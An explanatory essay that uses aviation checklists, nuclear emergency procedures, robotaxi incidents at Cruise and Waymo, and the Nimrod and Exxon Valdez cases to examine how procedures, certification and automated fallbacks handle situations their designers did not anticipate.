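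Procedures also need the right priorities. In a boiling-water reactor, lowering the pressure allows low-pressure pumps to inject water, but it can also stop the cooling pumps that run on the reactor's own steam. If no other pump is ready, operators who lower the pressure too far may lose their only cooling. Since the Fukushima accident, the owners of US boiling-water reactors have revised their guidelines so that operators stop lowering the pressure if going further would disable the systems cooling the core.

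Procedures can also conflict with each other. The committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety warned in 2011 that some plants' fire procedures involved cutting power to major electrical circuits, which might conflict with the emergency procedures. A fire that also disturbs the reactor could require a crew to follow both sets of procedures at once.

### US Airways Flight 1549

Airline checklists are closer to the older, event-based kind, since pilots generally pick one by identifying what has failed. On January 15, 2009, the crew of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, did so easily. Their aircraft struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. A bird of about eight pounds had entered each engine's core, while the certification test for the core used a bird of two and a half pounds. The captain called for the "Engine Dual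 Failure" checklist within about 20 seconds. The crew landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, and all 155 people aboard survived.

Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. It had not considered a low-altitude version, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). The three-page checklist had three parts, and the instructions for landing on water were in the last one. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* records that the crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in Part 1 and none of Parts 2 and 3.

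Some of the steps the pilots did reach were no use. The best speed for restarting the engines was 300 knots, which the aircraft was too low and slow to reach, but the first officer still spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them. Both engines were still burning fuel and were too damaged for a restart to help, but the pilots had no instrument that showed this.

The captain had also started the auxiliary power unit in the tail straight after the bird strike. Starting it was the eleventh step on the checklist, two steps beyond the last one the crew reached. The unit kept the aircraft's electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against stalling, which mattered because the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below its recommended minimum speed in the last 200 feet of the descent.

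The checklist was long partly because of an earlier improvement. Crews in previous accidents had struggled to switch between procedures, so in 2005 Airbus moved the instructions for ditching, or landing on water, into the engine failure checklist. Pilots no longer had to switch, but the ditching instructions now came after two parts that a crew at low altitude would not have time to finish.

The A320's approval for ditching had a similar weakness. It was based on more than 200 tests with scale models of two other aircraft of similar shape, the Airbus A300 and the Dassault Mercure. Airbus used these tests to work out how the A320 should touch the water so that the fuselage would stay in one piece.

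| | Assumed for approval | Flight 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | Available | Almost none |
| Airspeed | 118 knots | 125 knots |
| Angle of descent | 1° | 3.5° |
| Rate of descent | 3.5 feet per second | 12.5 feet per second |
| Average water pressure on the fuselage | 7.3 psi | 15.1 psi |

The 1° was twice the angle that Airbus recommended. After the accident, investigators asked pilots to ditch a simulated A320 without engine power at the recommended angle of half a degree. The pilots knew they would have to ditch and were in no danger, yet in 11 of 12 valid runs they came down at angles between 1.5° and 3.6°. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who approached fast, levelled off just above the water and let the speed fall until the aircraft settled.

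The FAA had checked that the aircraft's systems responded properly to each step of the ditching procedure, but nobody had to show that pilots could achieve the touchdown. On Flight 1549 the rear fuselage broke open, and passengers could not use the life rafts at the back. The NTSB named inadequate certification standards for ditching as one cause of this damage. The crew had working rafts at the front only because the airline happened to assign an aircraft equipped for long flights over water, which this route did not require.

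Training had the same gap as the checklist. US Airways pilots practised a double engine failure starting at 25,000 feet, and the exercise always ended with one engine running again. The NTSB recommended a checklist and simulator training for failures at low altitude. It also recommended guidelines for checklist design that covered "gates", which are instructions such as "if below 3,000 feet, go to step 27". A gate would have taken the crew of Flight 1549 straight to the ditching instructions, but designers must first recognise low altitude as a case that needs one.

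Checklists had been too long for an emergency before. In September 1998 the crew of Swissair Flight 111 noticed smoke while flying off the coast of Nova Scotia and began a checklist that would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the first signs of fire, killing all 229 people aboard. An industry group later produced a shorter template for smoke and fire that prompts pilots to consider landing immediately.

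On November 4, 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst after take-off from Singapore, and fragments cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines in the wing. The cockpit display produced dozens of fault messages, most with their own procedures. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. The software treated each fault separately, so the pilots had to judge which procedures still made sense for an aircraft with so many faults at once. When the display prompted them to move fuel between tanks, for example, they decided not to because they suspected that the damaged system would leak. They landed safely almost two hours after take-off.

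### Legal permission to depart from the rules

Regulators accept that the written rules will sometimes be wrong for an emergency. Under US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3(b), a pilot in command may deviate from the general flight rules in an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". For example, a captain with a fire on board may exceed the usual limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards. A separate rule similarly lets airline captains deviate from their company's operating procedures in an emergency, and requires them to report any deviation.

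The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is narrower. A plant may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, which set limits on how it operates, if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action that would protect people equally well is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must report it to the NRC. Technical specifications generally require plants to implement their emergency procedures, so the rule can also cover departures from those procedures.

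Both rules remove a legal obstacle, but a crew must still judge whether a departure will help. People may also fail to use the discretion they have, as reactor operators did in one of the simulator exercises described below.

### Reactor crews in simulators

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested how much reactor operators still had to think for themselves when they had symptom-based procedures. They filmed crews at two US plants responding to complicated accidents in training simulators. Up to 11 crews from each plant handled two accidents each, which gave 38 cases.

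In one accident, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and then through a heat exchanger into a second system. The plant had a procedure for leaks of this type, but crews could reach it only through a step that checked for radiation in a neighbouring building. Only one of the nine crews had a radiation reading there when it got to that step. Three others consulted the procedure anyway because they suspected such a leak. Most crews also searched for the leak using drawings and alarm records, and at least seven tried to isolate the heat exchanger, although only five had identified it as the source by the end.

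During the same accident, one crew got stuck in a loop:

1. The procedure for loss of coolant had them check the reactor's pressure. It was rising slightly, so they moved to a procedure for shutting down the emergency pumps.
2. They turned off all but one of the main emergency pumps, and the pressure began to fall.
3. Because the pressure was falling, they had to return to the start of the procedure for loss of coolant, where they turned the pumps back on.
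4. The pressure rose again, and they moved to the shutdown procedure for a second time.

The pumps could only just keep up with the leak, so the crew might have repeated the same steps indefinitely without reaching the procedure for cooling the reactor down. The crew's technical adviser noticed this and suggested leaving the pump off, so that the pressure would be falling at the next check and the crew could continue to the cooldown. An expert on the procedures later preferred restarting the pumps but ignoring the instruction to switch. Both solutions departed from the written steps and required someone to understand why those steps were there.

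The other accident was a loss of feedwater combined with a leaking relief valve on the pressuriser, the same type of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island. In one plant's version, a note in the procedure allowed crews to start a safety system early if conditions "degraded". Starting it would have made up for the leak but might have delayed the return of feedwater. Most crews did not realise that the decision was theirs, and few weighed the two effects. Most waited until conditions were bad enough to trigger a more explicit instruction.

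In the other plant's version, crews restored the feedwater and then returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most recognised that they should skip those steps. Coolant was also leaking from the valve, but two crews wrongly attributed the falling pressure to the cooling of the reactor, at least at first, and decided not to start the safety system.

In every scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, failed to find the source of the problem. The simulated plants still stayed safe, and Roth and colleagues thought the procedures would eventually have led these crews to prevent serious core damage. The study shows that gaps in the procedures can arise and that most crews can fill them, but not how often this happens in real emergencies, because the researchers chose accidents that would require judgment. It also had no comparison group that followed the procedures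 literally.

In a later international study at the Halden reactor project in Norway, 14 crews faced two versions of a burst steam generator tube. In the simpler version, the usual radiation readings showed which steam generator was damaged, and all but one crew isolated it within the researchers' time limit. In the harder version, a broken steam pipe hid those readings, and half the crews missed a slightly longer limit. The crews had symptom-based procedures, but the symptom that would normally have led them to the right one was missing.

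### Airline pilots and surprise

Pilots may not use the right procedure well, even if they have practised it, when an emergency surprises them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Nearly all the pilots responded well and in much the same way when the emergencies happened as they were used to, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

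This is probably because predictable training leaves out part of the task. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall does not have to recognise one. Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in 2017 with 20 airline pilots, who had more trouble following the recovery steps for a stall when it took them by surprise. Simulator tests for certification also tend to make a procedure look better than it is when the pilots know what is coming. The result of the A320 ditching trials is stronger because the pilots were fully prepared and still missed the target.

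In 2018 Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to handle an aircraft that had become difficult to control. One group practised with varied problems that came without warning, while the other practised in a fixed, predictable way. The pilots with varied training did better on a new, unexpected problem that required them to apply what they had learned differently. The result is promising, but the groups were small and the test came soon after training, so it does not show that the benefit would last until a real emergency years later.

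### Compliance and discretion

There is a good case for strict compliance. Experts write procedures over months, with time to calculate and test, whereas a crew may have minutes and be under great stress. Supervisors and regulators can more easily check whether people followed a written step than whether their judgment was sound. The simulator exercises suggest that a symptom-based procedure can keep a plant safe even when the crew has misunderstood the accident.

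But following the steps literally can be slow. In the simulated leaks, conditions would have become much worse before the written steps addressed them, leaving less time to deal with any further failure. Compliance also depends on somebody noticing when the assumptions behind an instruction no longer hold, as with the "stay put" advice to residents at Grenfell Tower.

Better writing can fix some of these gaps. For example, a procedure that requires operators to find a leak could include instructions for finding it. But the crews who could not reach the right leak procedure had a timing problem. Reaching it depended on whether the radiation reading appeared before or after they checked for it, and a small change in the size of the leak or the crew's pace could change that order. To prevent this, writers would have to anticipate the timing of each accident as well as its cause.

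Operators' discretion had mixed results at Davis-Besse in June 1985. When the main feedwater failed, an operator tried to start the backup supply before the automatic system did, but pressed the wrong two buttons and cut the backup off from both steam generators. Other staff then ran to open valves by hand and started a spare pump. The written procedure required bleed and feed once the steam generators were dry, but the shift supervisor held off because he expected feedwater to return soon. It returned after about 12 minutes, but that does not prove that waiting was right, because the supervisor could not be sure the repairs would work.

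Improvisation has also caused crashes. In December 2014, an AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore kept producing a warning about a fault in its rudder system. The crew followed the displayed procedure three times. Indonesian investigators concluded that after the fourth warning, someone in the cockpit cut power to two flight computers by pulling their circuit breakers. The captain had seen an engineer do this on the ground a few days earlier. Doing it in flight disconnected the autopilot and removed the automatic stall protection. The aircraft rolled, climbed steeply and stalled, and all 162 people aboard died. The original fault was minor, and the aircraft could have flown safely with it.

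A second opinion can catch some bad ideas before anyone acts on them. In one of the simulated leaks, a supervisor reached a step that would have sent the crew to the procedure for a burst steam generator tube, although the radiation readings showed no sign of one. He told his superior why he wanted to depart from the procedure and got approval before moving on. The exchange took about 15 seconds. It resembles the approval that the nuclear emergency rule requires, and it revealed an error in the procedure.

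The harm a crew's idea could do if it is wrong also matters. Starting the auxiliary power unit early on Flight 1549 gave the aircraft another source of electricity without taking anything away. Pulling the circuit breakers on the AirAsia flight removed protections that the pilots needed moments later and had no time to restore.

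## What automated vehicles do outside their approved conditions

A pilot or reactor operator can sometimes compensate when a procedure doesn't fit the situation. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do this, so its designers have to decide most of its responses in advance. Under the usual plan, the company defines the operational design domain, the car detects that it is leaving that domain, the software chooses a fallback, and the car reaches a minimal risk condition.

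Engineers distinguish levels of automation by how a vehicle responds outside its approved conditions. Under the standard SAE J3016, a Level 3 system can ask a person in the car to take over, but a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help.

### Drawing the boundary and noticing it

An operational design domain includes a map. A filing with the California Public Utilities Commission shows the area of Northern California where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, may carry passengers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an enlarged version in November 2025. A car can check its position against a map fairly easily, but weather, light and roadworks are harder to check because they change during a trip.

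Often a car cannot directly measure whether it has reached an approved limit. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approved only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car uses the sensor for its automatic wipers and treats the fastest wiper setting as the limit. This works because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the approved maximum. Similarly, a drone approved for winds below 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit, in case its sensor is slow or has drifted.

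A car can detect the boundary of its approved conditions too late, miss it or report one that isn't there. If the rain hovers around the limit, the car might switch every few seconds between classifying itself as inside and outside those conditions, so designers may make it wait before it resumes normal driving. Limits can also interact, in which case testers can check only some of the combinations. For example, a car may be allowed to drive in fog only by day, below a certain speed and with at least 10 metres of visibility.

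Hawkins and colleagues also ask designers to analyse what would happen outside the domain, but accept that designers can cover only what they can imagine. Even if a car recognises the boundary, it may not have time to avoid crossing it. For example, a flash flood may surround the car before it can turn back.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A machine-learning system, such as one that recognises road signs, learns from a set of training images. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ too much from those images. In one common method, a neural network represents each image as a long list of numbers. The system measures how far a new image's numbers are from those of the most similar training images and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

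The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose a car assesses 10,000 scenes a day, and 10 of them are truly unfamiliar.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes flagged | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Familiar scenes flagged by mistake | 200 of 9,990 | 10 of 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4% | 38% |

Each day, the low threshold catches three more unfamiliar scenes but also raises 190 more false alarms. If the car stops at every alarm, the low threshold is safer only if missing an unfamiliar scene is more than about 60 times as dangerous as a needless stop. That may well be true on a quiet street, but on a motorway a needless stop can itself cause a serious crash.

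Engineers also have to estimate these rates from unfamiliar scenes they chose for testing, so a detector that flags every kangaroo in the test set may still miss an overturned lorry.

An alarm also doesn't mean the car has left its approved domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review of the field by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), describes a sign detector for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain too few examples. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that was in the training set. In the last two cases the car is legally within its domain, but its software is unreliable.

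A car can also leave its approved domain without encountering anything unfamiliar. If the company approved it only for motorways and roadworks divert it to a minor road, it is outside its domain, but every image may look ordinary because the training set included plenty of minor roads.

The review gives other reasons why detection is difficult. Conditions can change after release, as when a camera mounting loosens or a system trained on daytime images has to work at night. Some unfamiliar situations arise from how road users interact or from the wider setting, so checking single images is not enough. Developers also need to decide in advance what the system will do after an alarm, and several of the incidents below went wrong at that stage.

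### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to return to the approved conditions, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again. A car in a sudden snowstorm can't do that, so it has to hand over control, stop, or continue more cautiously.

Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skill when they rarely drive. They may even take control from a car that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing.

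Some researchers want systems to adapt instead. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, tested this on a simulated autonomous ship. They described each situation by how many vessels of two types were nearby and how soon the ship could collide with one. Their program, SAVE, estimates how likely each situation is to lead to another or to a failure, and updates these estimates during the voyage. If the predicted risk exceeds a limit, SAVE rules out the most dangerous situation and recalculates. In the simulation, the ship avoided such situations by making an emergency stop.

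The researchers disturbed the simulation in 20 different ways, for instance by making other vessels speed up. SAVE brought the predicted risk back within the limits in 14 cases, while a fixed controller failed in all 20.

The limits were very loose, however. One allowed up to a 95% chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations, so staying within it did not make the ship safe. The experiment mainly shows that a system can redo this kind of calculation while running. SAVE also works only with situations that its designers have described. It might detect that fast vessels have become more dangerous, but it cannot represent a drifting cable.

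### The Cruise collision

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, but it badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath, then began to pull over while she was still there.

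The software classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi started pulling over to clear the lane, as it was programmed to do. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. If the software had recognised a frontal collision, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. The taxi finally stopped because one of its wheels was spinning against her leg and the software treated this as a wheel-speed fault.

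The designers had made the fallback depend on the type of collision, so when the system misidentified the type, it took an action meant for a different kind of collision. They could have had the car stay put after any collision with a person, or after any collision until a human had checked the scene. This would block traffic more often, including after minor bumps.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, such an event might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless fleet had covered only about 5 million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of one or more such collisions in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could not have relied on road driving to reveal the problem.

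California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision. According to a California State Assembly paper, the company lost both its permit to deploy vehicles and its permit to test them without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars began to block streets. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

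Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights by designing its cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

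These delays can grow quickly. Suppose that 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. Cars hardly wait when they send 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. There may be enough workers if cars run into trouble independently, but a citywide outage affects all the cars at once, as the flood at Fukushima Daiichi affected the plant's generators.

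In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the case exposed a gap in SAE J3016. The standard sets no minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so a company might claim that a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached one. Smith has pushed for four years to add such a minimum. Smith also argues that a car that pauses in traffic to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3.

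Smith also points out that the outage could have cut off wireless communication, leaving the cars unable to reach the remote staff. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets also depended on moving them in the right order.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the outage, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce the backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, much as raising the threshold in out-of-distribution detection sends fewer cases to a human.

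### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 involved failures at different steps. The company files recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

| Filed | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for school buses, then moved off too early | Software update |
| May 2026 | Detected floodwater on faster roads, slowed and continued | Avoid places and times with a higher flood risk |
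| July 2026 | Drove at speed through freeway construction zones | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stop freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for a police officer directing traffic | Software update |

The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, in which an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept driving. A better flood detector would not have solved the problem, because the car detected the water and then responded wrongly.

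On the same day, Waymo narrowed the approved conditions for all 3,791 affected vehicles by adding weather-related restrictions and changing their maps. This reduced the risk immediately, but the cars still needed a better response to any flood the restrictions didn't cover. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report with a description of the final remedy.

In both the school bus and police recalls, a car stopped and then moved again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars setting off while a bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In the police case, a car was following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision resulted. The Cruise taxi had also stopped before it dragged the pedestrian. A car therefore needs a good reason to move again, and no longer seeing why it stopped is not enough.

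The school bus update may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Before Waymo offered rides on freeways, it drove millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It also generated artificial scenarios by varying the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles, and worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol.

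Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software might not recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Out-of-distribution detection could help with the first problem but not the second, because there the car has already recognised the zone.

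Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The updated software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car if it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25.

Waymo vehicles continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

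California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. It also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

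Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept them off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

The June software update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Comparing the 13 entries in April and May with the 11 in October and November would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they met in each period. The entries were also clustered. Because the cars run the same software, several can make the same mistake at one confusing closure in a single day.

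### How the crash record can still be good

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That distance is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but RAND's figure was for deaths and assumed that none would occur.

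These rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. If each of the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn had added an injury crash, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Even a serious problem barely changes an average over so many miles if it is rare.

The incidents do not affect the figure, because they happened after June and none caused a crash. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways, so the comparison is a guide to ordinary streets and gives little information about freeway roadworks.

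The absence of a crash in 11 incidents is weak evidence of safety. Even if the incidents were independent, the chance of a collision each time a car entered a closed lane could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Construction workers may be on foot in those lanes, so a regulator has reason to act before there is a collision.

There is good evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers in the conditions they usually drive in. Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, publishes the data, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller difference than Waymo did, but still a large one. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, according to Benzinga's *Waymo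 Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, but most of its driving there took place after the study period.

The comparison has limits even for ordinary streets. Waymo's adjustment does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo can also withdraw its cars when flooding is likely, while the human figures include people who drove anyway. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

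Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. That is a large difference overall, but three crashes are too few to show which unusual conditions are most dangerous.

### What the rules require

The United States has no federal standard for what an automated vehicle must do when it leaves its operational design domain. NHTSA can order or oversee a recall, but usually only after a defect has appeared on the road. In July 2026, its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave, with tests to measure their performance. The agency hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know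 for certain whether a vehicle complies. These tests would also have to use a finite set of scenarios.

The federal government has also put informal pressure on companies. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department of Transportation describes a vehicle that cannot interact safely with emergency crews as a danger to the public.

Some states set their own requirements. Arizona and Texas require driverless vehicles to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. California requires companies to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. This certification works well for a map boundary, but less well for a closed lane that the car fails to recognise.

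The United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available. The system must recognise when it is reaching the limits of its domain and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

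At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. In the 35 seconds that some drivers needed before they could steer steadily, it would travel more than a kilometre. The car therefore has to handle the situation both before and for some time after the driver takes over, or warn the driver well before it reaches the limit of its approved conditions.

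A UN working party has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that covers vehicles without a driver. It relies more on a safety case and audits of how the company manages safety than on one prescribed manoeuvre.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, define a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must recognise the limits of its domain and enter this state when it cannot continue. After an accident, it must aim to reach the same state, and it may not resume normal driving until self-checks or a human operator confirms that it is safe.

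In the Cruise collision, this rule would have forbidden the taxi to resume its trip. But it might not have forbidden the pull-over, because the taxi was moving to reach a safer place to stop.

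## How organisations come to treat certified systems as safe

Approvals and safety rules work only if people remember which conditions they cover. Organisations often forget, in ways that accident investigators and sociologists have studied. Staff may treat compliance as proof of safety, or write plans whose main effect is to reassure. They may get used to operating outside the tested range because nothing has gone wrong yet, or assume that someone else has done the checking.

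### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The government commissioned an independent review from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already written a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Nimrod review blamed the safety case's failure on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe may write its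 safety case by collecting evidence that it is. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished assessing them, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Nimrod entered service in 1969, but its makers extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Much of the record therefore came from aircraft without the combination that probably caused the fire. The 737's long record contributed to a similar mistake about the MAX.

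*Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that were very long, routinely outsourced, audited only for process, and prepared with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. The Nimrod Review recommended calling them "risk cases" instead, presumably so that the people writing them would start by looking for dangers.

MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. But the aircraft's duct had been dangerous for years before anyone wrote the safety case. The Haddon-Cave review, in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, argues that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The accident shows how badly people can use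 safety cases, but not whether another method would have worked better. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators, but this does not show that they are ineffective.

### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examines plans for disasters that nobody had much experience of handling, such as nuclear war and very large oil spills, and calls many of them "fantasy documents". They describe a response in detail, but the planners have little basis for thinking it would work. Their main effect is to persuade the public, and often the organisation itself, that the danger is under control. Clarke does not accuse most planners of lying. They often fill the gap in their knowledge by comparing the unfamiliar disaster to a familiar one, for example by treating a huge spill as a larger version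 of a small one.

One of Clarke's examples is the oil-spill plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the tanker terminal at Valdez, thought a spill would most likely involve 1,000 to 2,000 barrels. Its plan also included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill, which Alyeska expected about once in 241 years.

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Under the spill response plan, equipment was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. But Alyeska's response barge was out of service with its equipment unloaded, and took about 14 hours to arrive. Crews had recovered little oil when a storm spread the slick three days after the grounding. They eventually recovered less than 15% of what had spilled.

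The spill alone does not prove that Alyeska's estimate was wrong. Tankers had used the terminal for about 12 years, so even if such a spill happened only once in 241 years on average, there was about a 5% chance of one in that time. The failed response is better evidence against the plan, because Alyeska could have discovered most of the problems in a realistic drill. After the spill, Alyeska kept more equipment and trained crews ready, provided escort vessels for tankers, and held regular exercises.

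Any plan for a rare disaster goes beyond its writers' experience, so it can be hard to tell before the disaster happens whether the plan is a "fantasy document". A useful check is whether the people named in the plan have practised it with the equipment they would use.

Before 2011, Japanese utilities and officials had won support for nuclear plants partly by telling residents that a severe accident could not happen, which made it harder to prepare for one. The IAEA named the widespread belief that such an accident was unthinkable as a major factor in the Fukushima disaster. TEPCO, the plant's owner, admitted in 2012 that it had worried that new measures against severe accidents might suggest its existing plants were unsafe, alarm local residents and help opponents in court. The same worry would have discouraged any reassessment of the tsunami that the Fukushima plant was designed to withstand.

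TEPCO made this admission while trying to show that it had reformed, so it had a reason to blame its old culture. Still, the admission was damaging, and it fits the Japanese regulator's earlier decision to leave a long loss of power out of its requirements.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

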